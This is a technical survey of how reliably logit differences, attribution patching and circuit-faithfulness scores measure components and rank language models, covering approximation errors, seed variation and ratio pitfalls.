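| 2 | −2.67 | −0.89 |
| 3 | −3.00 | −0.75 |
| 4 | −3.20 | −0.64 |
| Mean | −2.96 | −0.76 |

A thousand prompts like these would give a very precise estimate of about −0.76. The error is bias, which a bootstrap would not detect because every resampled dataset contains it. In classical test theory, this bias is part of the true score, so a biased ranking of heads can be perfectly reliable.

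The bias can change the ranking of heads because heads saturate to different degrees, so their scores don't all shrink by the same factor. Even within one head, the estimates in the table put the prompts in the reverse order of their effects, with the smallest estimate for the prompt that has the largest effect.

The coefficient of variation also rises, from 0.07 for the exact effects to 0.13 for the estimates. Méloux and colleagues found an increase in GPT-2 small too, where an edge's coefficient was often about 0.5 for exact effects but above 1 under EAP. They attribute the increase to noise from the approximation, but the rise from 0.07 to 0.13 involved no randomness. If the coefficient doubles from 0.5 to 1, a researcher needs four times as many prompts to measure the average estimate with the same relative precision, and that average may still be far from the average effect. EAP's means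 were generally smaller than the exact ones, as they would be if many edges were saturated.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) examines the errors in a GPT-2 example. A few components account for most of the total error, and the errors on a single prompt don't average out to zero. Each component's error is also similar across prompts from the same task, so a researcher can correct the bias by patching a few components exactly, measuring how far off the gradient estimates tend to be, and adjusting the estimates for the rest.

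### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang instead calculate most of the error from the model itself. Write $\delta$ for the change in an activation and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Then

$$\text{exact effect} = \text{gradient} \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term. Computing the second-order term takes one more backward pass per head. In the saturating example, the second-order term is ½ × 9 × (−0.125) = −0.56, which moves the estimate from −0.75 to −1.31. That is still less than half of the true effect, because the patch is large and the curve bends a lot. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives −2.71.

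Correcting for the curvature of the patched component alone is not enough. Zhang and Wang found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than that of an individual neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

They measured each method's average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Some of their results:

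| Model and task | Gradient only | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction works very well in the first three rows. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error, because the patch moves the activation too far for a local formula to be accurate.

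The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Integrated gradients with ten steps along each head's own path left errors of 40.6 in Gemma and 63.9 in Pythia, almost the same as the five corrected steps. Finer steps are unlikely to close the gap, because these two different ways of following the path gave similar results that both differed from exact patching. These tasks also used an odd counterfactual, replacing the token at one position with a random one. All the figures are for the log-probability of the correct token. The softmax adds curvature that a logit difference doesn't have, so the errors for logit differences could be smaller.

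A method can make large errors in effect size and still rank components well. In GPT-2, plain attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects on indirect object identification. Zhang and Wang closely examine a head in layer 4 that detects repeated names. It ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which understates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A 20-head circuit chosen by gradient would omit this head on any set of similar prompts. The correction raises it to 12th.

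They also propose a warning sign called a reliability score, which is unrelated to the psychometric coefficient. It is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate, or 0.56/0.75 = 0.75 in the saturating example. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The score is a reasonable way to decide which components to check by exact patching. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged at a stricter cut-off of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

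### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) change the backward pass of attribution patching without increasing the compute it needs. Their method, relevance patching, treats some factors that depend on the activation as constants. For instance, a common activation function in MLP layers multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. Relevance patching holds the gate at its value on the original prompt, and does the same with the scale that a normalisation layer divides by.

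The saturating curve can be written as $a$ times $4/(1+a)$. Relevance patching holds that fraction at its original value of 1, which gives a slope of 1 and an estimate of −3, equal to the true effect. The two match only because the counterfactual activation is 0. If it were 1, the true effect would be −1, but relevance patching would estimate −2 and the plain gradient would estimate −0.5.

Rezaei Jafari's team tested the method in eight models on 100 prompts for indirect object identification, scored by logit difference. The table gives correlations with exact patching for four of these models, with attribution patching before the slash and relevance patching after it.

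| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 |

Attribution patching was good for attention heads in GPT-2 small but nearly useless for its MLP layers. Nanda had warned about the first MLP layer, which acts as an extension of the embedding, so patching it changes almost everything later layers receive. He also expected trouble in the residual stream, where patches are large and pass through normalisation. Relevance patching fixed most of this in the smaller models but was still mediocre in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

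A correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were a quarter of the exact effect, the correlation would still be 1.

### A close approximation or a good circuit?

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tests many of these methods on the MIB benchmark, which ranks all of a model's heads and MLP layers in one list. The scores below are areas under the faithfulness curve on validation data. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

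| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect objects | Average of 12 model-task pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Relevance patching | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Conductance | 1.37 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.53 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
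| Exact patching | 1.55 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

Increasing the number of integrated gradients steps from five to ten turned a useless ranking in Qwen into a good one, and increasing it to thirty added nothing. Conductance scored about the same as integrated gradients with five steps. It used the same number of backward passes, so it probably took five steps too, whereas Wu and colleagues used 200. Comparing the two formulas can be uninformative if neither uses enough steps. The number of steps mattered much less for edges, where going from five to ten raised the average only from 1.56 to 1.61.

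Relevance patching did no better than chance in GPT-2 small, even though its correlations with exact patching had been 0.96 or higher in that model. Those correlations compared heads only with other heads and MLP layers only with other MLP layers, so they don't show whether the method ranks heads correctly against MLP layers. Arora and colleagues found that weak gradient methods disagreed with strong ones mainly about MLP layers, and leaving out one essential layer can ruin a circuit. The details of the backward pass also matter. AttnLRP, a related method with special rules for attention, scored 1.40 in GPT-2 small.

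Integrated gradients with ten steps beat exact patching on average. Exact patching changes one component at a time, so others can compensate, whereas testing a circuit replaces many at once. The components with the largest individual effects therefore may not form the best circuit. The direction of patching made a bigger difference than any approximation. When Arora's team restored original activations one at a time instead of removing them, the average fell to 0.28. Closeness to exact patching is the right standard for a claim about one head, but it only roughly predicts how well a circuit will perform.

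### Settings that change which edges remain

Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and found circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven configurations. These varied the formula, whether scores were combined by sum or median, and whether replacement activations came from the counterfactual or from an average. For each task, they compared the seven circuits with a median circuit, which matched at least one of them. Three had an overlap below 0.1. The sizes and indices imply how many edges they shared:

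| Task and configuration | Edges | Edges in median circuit | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, EAP-IG on inputs, median | 10 | 28 | 3 | 0.086 |
| Greater-Than, EAP-IG on activations | 17 | 28 | 4 | 0.098 |
| Indirect objects, slopes at the two ends only | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.071 |

These circuits have only 3 to 33 edges each, so the Jaccard index is coarse. Differences in circuit size also lower it. Even if the median circuit had contained all ten edges in the first row, the index would have been only 0.36. In the base version of Llama, one configuration gave a 448-edge circuit for indirect object identification that contained all seven edges of the median circuit, but the index was 0.016.

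Some settings changed the result less than the lowest figures suggest. On Greater-Than, switching only from average to counterfactual replacements reduced the circuit from 28 edges to 16, all of which were in the original circuit. On subject-verb agreement, every configuration had an overlap of at least 0.53.

More seriously, many of these circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour. On indirect object identification, all seven disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The five that used counterfactual replacements ranged from 3 to 12 edges, yet all had the same 69% error and, to two digits, the same divergence from the model's output distribution. Similarly, on Greater-Than, five circuits of 10 to 23 edges all had an error of 20%. Most likely, so few edges hardly affect the output, which comes almost entirely from the replaced activations. If so, these comparisons show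 that the settings change which edges a very small circuit includes, but can't show that they lead to different working explanations of the behaviour.

### Weak and strong noise

A researcher can add random noise to the original prompt's embeddings instead of writing a counterfactual prompt. Méloux and colleagues tried nine noise levels from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. The circuits changed with the noise level, and the overlap between them varied most, relative to its mean, at a noise level of about 0.2.

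Weak noise tests how the model responds to small disturbances, and strong noise tests what happens when it loses most of the input, so it isn't surprising that different edges matter. At intermediate levels, some random draws may destroy the behaviour while others leave it intact, which could explain the peak near 0.2. As Méloux's team point out, changing the noise level changes what is being tested, so a circuit found at one level may not describe the task in general.

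### Random seeds in the search

EAP, EAP-IG and CEAP are deterministic once the prompts are fixed, but methods that learn a circuit by training involve randomness. Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka attribution gives each component a score and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. At each training step, it draws a random pair of prompts and a random circuit size, so the sequence of draws depends on the random seed. It then softly replaces the components that score too low for a circuit of that size and changes the scores to preserve the right answer's lead.

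They trained it with three seeds on each of the benchmark's 12 model-task pairs. On nine of them, the area under the faithfulness curve had a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.031, with means between about 1.5 and 2.3. The other three were question-answering tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, with standard deviations of 0.109, 0.194 and 0.426. The largest was on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. The seed used for the headline result scored 2.99 there, but the mean was 2.50, so the other two seeds must have averaged about 2.26.

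Three seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, but a difference of 0.7 between runs is large enough to reverse a close comparison between methods. Training for ten times as many steps raised the ARC-Challenge validation score from 2.96 to 3.61, which suggests that scores have not settled after the standard 500 steps. The seeds agreed much better on how often the right answer kept the higher logit, with a standard deviation of 0.008 on the same task, so the choice of seed mostly changed the size of the right answer's lead. These figures don't show whether different seeds selected the same components.

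## Can logit differences rank models, checkpoints or training seeds?

Among the things researchers score with logit differences, whole models are the most like people taking a test. Each model gets a score, such as its mean logit difference or the mean effect of patching one kind of head, and the ranking is reliable if another set of prompts would put the models in the same order. That is more likely when the models differ more, but they often hardly differ on the standard tasks.

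### Tasks that every model can do

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints (copies of each model saved during training). They chose four simple tasks, including indirect object identification, because small models can learn them. Every model except the weakest ended training at about the same level of performance. Such tasks are sensible for studying circuits, but they leave few differences by which to rank the models, as with the laboratory tasks behind the reliability paradox.

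Suppose several models have true mean logit differences of about 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between models, and the choice of prompts adds an independent error of 0.1 to each mean. Every mean is 35 standard errors above zero, yet the reliability for ranking the models is

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.2$$

If the models' true means had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same prompts would rank them with a reliability of 0.96.

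How well ordinary benchmarks rank models also depends on the spread of their scores. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) checked how often a ranking of small models trained on different data held for models with a billion parameters. The ratio of the spread between models to the noise in their scores predicted this well (a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks), but neither spread nor noise did by itself. Scores on the benchmark HellaSwag, for instance, were steady from one checkpoint to the next but too close together to separate the models.

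Subtraction can shrink the differences between models that a ranking depends on. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets and used small ones to predict which dataset would produce the better large model. On five of ten benchmarks, the probability of the right answer predicted this better at small scales than the margin, which subtracts the probability of the most likely wrong answer. The total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, also predicted it well. Better data probably makes a small model assign more probability to every plausible answer, and the margin removes that shared improvement. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) similarly found that comparing the right answer with a few specific wrong ones weakens the relationship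 between a score and a model's scale. These results concern differences in probability rather than logits, and removing the shared part may help someone who wants to isolate one mechanism.

Difference scores can still rank systems that really differ. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) is a benchmark of 28 AI voice systems whose main score is a difference between differences, calculated from passes and fails. It reports that a selected subset of 80 to 100 test cells reproduced the full ranking with a Kendall correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order. The full benchmark includes the subset, which somewhat inflates the correlation.

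### Change between checkpoints

Subtracting a model's score at one checkpoint from its score at a later one gives a change score in the original sense, like a student's gain over a course. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked indirect object identification through the training of Pythia-160M. At step 2,000 the mean logit difference was −0.753, meaning the wrong name had the higher logit on average. By the end of training it was +3.790, a gain of about 4.5.

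They also patched the activations at the second mention of the repeated name. This raised the logit difference by 0.953 at step 2,000 and lowered it by 4.123 at the end of training. The patching effect therefore changed by about −5.1, and computing that change takes eight logits per prompt. Replacing the activations with random vectors gave nearly the same effects (+0.920 and −4.126), so the reversal doesn't depend on their choice of counterfactual.

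The early preference for the wrong name also appeared in nine more training runs of the model. In each, accuracy in choosing between the two names fell below 50% at some point, to 27.7% on average. The dip is therefore robust, but the average doesn't show whether some runs reliably dip lower than others.

Willett's advice to measure growth more than twice is easy to follow here, because each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints. But fitting a straight line to the growth would miss the dip, as would comparing only the first and last checkpoints. The choice of checkpoint is also a facet. Heineman's team found that a billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of training, and that averaging several checkpoints made predictions more accurate.

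The choice of prompts may matter more at some checkpoints than at others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that a model's circuits for different inputs become consistent early in training and then grow less alike. If patching effects behave the same way, a prompt set large enough to give a reliable average early on may be too small later.

### What recurs when a model is trained again

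Training a model again with a different random seed changes its starting weights, the order of its data or both. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine new training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten per size with the originals. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model where the training loss had spiked. But models trained with different seeds often gave different answers to individual questions, with agreement of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for gender bias also varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal's team suspected that the tests were unreliable and that the models' biases didn't really differ that much, but checking this would take a reliability analysis.

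Before these runs existed, Tigges and colleagues had only one training run per model size. They found circuits at successive checkpoints in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the logit difference for the indirect-object and pronoun tasks and the probability difference for the other two. Individual attention heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. The model's performance held up because other heads took over.

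For indirect objects, they measured how much of the possible effect on the logit difference passed through each type of head. They concluded that the algorithm persists while the heads change, because these shares generally stayed above 50% once the circuit had formed. Since they selected the heads again at each checkpoint based on what the heads did, this is evidence that the same kind of mechanism recurs, not that the same components do. Even the same kind of head can have opposite effects in different models. Heads that suppress names already in the prompt lower the correct answer's logit in GPT-2 small, but lower the wrong answer's logit in the Pythia models.

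A more basic problem with matching components by name across seeds is that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 3 in one model to correspond to head 3 in another (Trott, 2025, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*). *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compared induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. Three seeds that began from the same random weights in the model's main layers, but with different embeddings, data order and tokenizers, shared no induction heads. When the seeds instead started from main layers already trained on English, the Jaccard index between their sets of induction heads was 0.83–0.87. If each seed had six induction heads placed at random among the model's 144, two seeds would share only 0.25 heads on average. An index of zero between independently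 trained models is therefore weak evidence that they work differently.

Researchers can instead match heads by behaviour. Trott measured how strongly heads attended to the previous token and found that previous-token heads emerged around step 1,000 in every seed and model size, though their positions varied more than their timing. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, paired each head with the most similar head in the same layer of a retrained model. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of their attention patterns was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in layer 5. These figures are higher than a typical pairing would give because each head was matched with the best of eight candidates, and heads with similar attention patterns can still affect the output differently.

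He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured something closer to a patching effect. In ten seeds of Pythia-160M, they patched chosen heads and counted how often the model then preferred the counterfactual prompt's answer, which amounts to how often the logit difference changes sign. All ten models were 91–99% accurate on indirect objects. To succeed more than 90% of the time, they had to patch exactly one head in two models, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the tenth model, the smallest set they found had five heads.

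Some of this variation probably comes from heads close to the cut-off. But the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of prompts in one model and 23.6% in another, a gap too large for borderline heads to explain. In the most closely tracked run, the best head's success rate fell from 93% to 29% during training, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

| Study | Training runs | Score | What recurred |
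|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | 1 per size | Logit or probability difference | Types of head, but not the same heads |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 10 at each of 5 sizes | Accuracy and individual answers | Accuracy, but only some of the answers |
| Trott | 9 at each of 4 sizes | Attention to the previous token | Type of head and its timing, position less so |
| Bali and colleagues | 50 per small design, 5 for GPT-2 small's | Similarity of attention patterns | Early and late heads more than middle ones |
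| He and colleagues | 10 at one size | How often patching changes the answer | Accuracy, but not the number of heads |
| Dahiya and Blondin | 9 extra at one size | Accuracy between two names | The early dip |

### Do two models' logits share a scale?

A given logit difference corresponds to the same odds in any model, but models differ in general confidence. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 1.5 leaves every ranking of tokens unchanged, but it multiplies every logit difference and every patching effect by 1.5. A head with an effect of −3 would then have an effect of −4.5, even though its computation had not changed.

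Training can produce much larger gaps than that. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compares small networks trained with different objectives, using ten seeds for each. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for language models, keeps pushing the right answer's logit above the others. Networks trained with it had a mean margin of 2.69 between logits, compared with 0.49 for networks trained to minimise squared error. But confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both (0.842 and 0.836, where 0.5 is chance). These aren't language models, but the result shows that a fivefold gap in margins need not reflect a difference in ability.

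Scale also complicates comparisons between checkpoints. When Dahiya and Blondin inserted random vectors at a control position, the effect grew from −0.815 early in training to −4.450 at the end. The raw effects can't show whether the position became more important or the model simply became more confident. The sign reversal at the repeated name is safer evidence, because rescaling can't produce one.

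*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) recommends using probabilities to compare models, partly because absolute logit scales often differ between them. Probabilities share a fixed range, but a more confident model still has probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

Standardising can also lower reliability by removing a real difference between models. Suppose three models are identical except that their logits are multiplied by 0.8, 1 and 1.2, giving mean logit differences of 2.8, 3.5 and 4.2. New prompts would reproduce that ranking almost perfectly. Dividing each mean by the same model's standard deviation across prompts makes all three scores equal, and the reliability falls to zero. That is the correct result, because the only stable difference was in confidence. Raw scores are therefore better for comparing confidence, while standardised scores help someone comparing mechanisms see that the raw ranking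 didn't reflect a difference in mechanism.

Subtracting each model's own mean as well makes every model average zero, so the models can no longer be ranked. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, had to standardise this way because his five prompt formats for measuring models' stated preferences gave scores in different units. He could compare only how each model ordered 15 outcomes, such as being shut down. That ordering had a reliability of 0.348 across formats, and he estimated that raising it to 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

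### Split halves of a contrast score

*The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of a stereotype score made by two subtractions. The first takes the average log-probability per token of "are good at math" after "Boys" and subtracts the same average after "Girls". In one Llama model the difference was −0.33, which seems to favour girls. But for "are bad at math" it was −0.48, also towards girls. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives +0.15, a weak association between boys and being good at maths. This second subtraction removes the model's general tendency to assign either phrase a higher probability after "Girls".

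Stepanova's team randomly split each stereotype's paraphrases, about ten on average, into two halves. They scored every stereotype on each half, ignoring the direction of the bias, and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this 200 times for each of nine models in each of four languages. The average rank correlation was 0.629 when they averaged the score over comparison groups, 0.675 when they took the largest difference, and 0.617 for a related measure based on mutual information. Rankings were most consistent in English and least consistent in Chinese.

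Half the paraphrases give a noisier score than all of them, so these correlations understate the reliability of the full score. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula raises the split-half rank correlation of 0.629 to a reliability of about 0.77 for the full set of paraphrases, although *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes that the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. Each half contained about five paraphrases, so by the same formula a single wording would have a reliability of only about 0.25.

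The objects being ranked here were stereotypes within one model, not models. For models, the closest evidence is an analysis of variance of the mutual-information scores for 98 stereotypes, in which the choice of model explained only 4.37% of the variance. That sounds hopeless, but each model's average covers 392 scores. Dividing each share of the variance by its degrees of freedom gives a rough reliability for those averages:

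$$1 - \frac{64.60/3300}{4.37/8} \approx 0.96$$

The unexplained share here is 64.60%. If the four languages are also only a sample of the languages that matter, a similar calculation gives about 0.84. So a contrast score may well rank models reliably after enough averaging, though the ranking could partly reflect confidence.

### Reliability with models as the object

Nobody appears to have published a reliability coefficient for ranking models, checkpoints or seeds by logit differences or patching effects. The closest measurement inside models is in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), which examines a score for how well a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. To compute the score, researchers average the activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on prompts that don't, and measure how well the resulting direction separates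 other prompts.

Noël calculated the score for four Qwen2.5 models with 36 pairs of framings around identical task text. The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance, and the reliability with a single pair of framings was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Stepanova's averages were much more reliable, even though the model also accounted for a small share of the variance, because much of their noise was specific to individual stereotypes and averaging reduced it. In Noël's data, changing the framing reordered the models, and this effect was shared by all items under a framing, so averaging over more items would not remove it. Larger models tended to score higher with 21 of the framing pairs and lower with the other 15.

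The choice of prompts can also change how models rank in behavioural tests. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how much irrelevant context changes a model's performance on each question. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, these changes had a corrected split-half reliability of at least 0.75 in all eight models but were almost uncorrelated between models. Irrelevant context thus consistently affects different questions in different models, so a different selection of questions could favour a different model.

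The PolyPythias runs would make the missing study practical, since a researcher could score ten seeds on the same prompts in several templates. The number of models would then be the main limit. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates a reliability of 0.251 for ranking five models on safety tests, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Ten seeds would give a narrower interval, but even with unlimited prompts, an estimate of 0.80 would have an interval of about 0.58 to 0.94.

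## When does dividing one logit difference by another mislead?

Faithfulness avoids one problem with comparing models, because multiplying all of a model's logits by 1.5 doesn't change the ratio of two logit differences. But on some prompts, the full model gives both answers nearly equal logits, and dividing by its logit difference can turn a small discrepancy into a very large one.

### Two ways to average a ratio

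Researchers usually normalise faithfulness by subtracting the empty circuit's logit difference from both the circuit's and the full model's before dividing. Suppose for simplicity that the empty circuit scores zero, so faithfulness is just the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. Here are two invented prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit minus full model | Ratio |
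|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 5.0 |
| Mean | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0 | 2.95 |

Averaging first and then dividing gives 2.05/2.05 = 1.0, a perfect score. Dividing first and then averaging gives 2.95. To see why they differ, write $c_i$ for the circuit's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $f_i$ for the full model's:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i f_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{c_i}{f_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

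The ratio of averages is therefore a weighted average of the per-prompt ratios. In this example, it gives the first prompt 98% of the weight and the second 2%, whereas the average of ratios weights them equally.

Neither number describes this circuit well. Its score differs from the full model's by 0.4 on both prompts, but these errors cancel in the ratio of averages. The average of ratios exaggerates the second error and is also very sensitive to the sign of a small denominator. If the full model had scored −0.1 on the second prompt instead of 0.1, that prompt's ratio would be −5 and the average of ratios would fall from 2.95 to −2.05. The ratio of averages would only rise from 1.0 to 1.05.

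### What went into the 87%

Wang and colleagues' 87% figure for the indirect object circuit is a ratio of averages. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other ways to see how much the figure depended on the method.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges, but they tested it by replacing the outputs of whole attention heads. That leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including connections that the circuit doesn't contain. They also used average activations as replacements and treated token positions separately. Changing these choices, or the calculation, moved the score:

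| Change | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace edges outside the circuit, not heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when positions are kept separate |
| Use activations from single prompts, not averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for heads |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average the replacement activations over more prompts | Higher |
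| Test only prompts that name the repeated person first | Higher than for the other name order |
| Average the per-prompt ratios | Much higher |

A score over 100% means the circuit separates the two names by more than the full model does. Miller and colleagues found this worrying because the edge test with separate positions best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent.

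Some of these choices have a right answer, such as testing a circuit of edges by replacing edges. Others change which question is being tested. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries information that the model uses only to work out token positions. Replacing that edge's activation with zeros destroys the information, so the circuit must include the edge. The edge can be left out if its activation is instead replaced with one from another prompt, which changes nothing because positions are the same in every prompt.

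The choice of replacement activations matters a lot even when researchers subtract an empty circuit's score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 with average activations, 0.644 with activations from single prompts, and 0.906 with constants trained to disturb the model as little as possible.

The empty circuit's score can change faithfulness by itself, because the shortfall from 1 is

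$$1 - f = \frac{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

Wang and colleagues' circuit fell short by 0.46 out of 3.56, or 13%. If the empty circuit scored −3.56, as it might when every counterfactual prompt reverses the answer, the same shortfall would be only 6% of the range, and faithfulness would be 0.94.

Mueller and colleagues settled many of these choices in advance for the MIB benchmark. Citing Miller's team, they fix one counterfactual for every prompt and count every circuit's size in edges. This makes scores comparable between methods, but a circuit that does well with these counterfactuals could still do badly with others.

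### Extreme scores on single prompts

Wu and colleagues investigated where the outliers come from. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is perfect. Their main example used GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", scored by a difference in probability. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267. Adding more edges should have lowered this, but raised it to around 80.

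A difference in probability lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit and the full model can differ by at most 2. For the score to reach 80, the denominator must have been 0.025 or less. The denominator is how much the full model's output changes between the counterfactual prompt and the original, so changing the noun from singular to plural barely changed the output on this prompt.

Unfaithfulness scores varied enormously even when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, so the variation is not fully explained by a circuit built from average scores suiting some prompts better than others. Unfaithfulness tended to be worse on prompts where the full model's effect was small. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because dividing by a small number would produce it even if the circuits were equally good everywhere. It is more informative that the unnormalised gap between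 circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

But the gap didn't shrink as fast as the effect. Wu and colleagues attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. When the full model's effect is large, a few important edges contribute much more than usual, while the many minor edges contribute about the same. A circuit of fixed size keeps the important edges, so it captures most of a large effect but a smaller share of a small one.

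Suppose that on the first of the two invented prompts, the edges in the circuit contribute 3.6 and the excluded edges contribute +0.4, while on the second they contribute 0.5 and −0.4. Ignoring signs, the excluded edges contribute the same amount on both prompts, but that amount is 10% of the total on the first (0.4 out of 4.0) and 44% on the second (0.4 out of 0.9).

A single prompt is also a poor test because a bad circuit can match the model on it by luck. That may be how a circuit with 31 edges scored 0.267. Wu and colleagues therefore also report a "pessimistic" score, the worst unfaithfulness at a given circuit size or any larger one.

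They conclude that the variation between prompts is "largely benign" because the extreme values come mostly from the division and don't mean that the circuit has missed something important.

### When a small denominator hides a real failure

This is a reasonable conclusion about most prompts, but the ratio can't show which ones. An unfaithfulness of 80 could come from an effect of 0.001 and a gap of 0.08, which is harmless, or from an effect of 0.025 and a gap of 2, which would mean the circuit reversed the model's preference. The effect can also be small because the model strongly prefers a plural verb after both the original and the counterfactual prompt, rather than because it is undecided. A circuit could then get that preference badly wrong.

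*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives three examples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on multiple-choice marketing questions. Each score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The paper's alternative measure divides the absolute gap by the absolute size of the full model's effect, caps the result at 1 and subtracts it from 1.

| Question | Full model | Counterfactual | Circuit | Absolute gap | Faithfulness | Capped measure |
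|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 1.09 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the second question, the counterfactual made the model better at the task. This makes the denominator negative, so the circuit gets a faithfulness above 1 for doing worse than the full model. The capped measure treats gaps in both directions alike and can't become arbitrarily large. But it gives zero both to the first circuit, which was off by 0.14, and to the third, which turned a nearly certain right answer into a wrong one.

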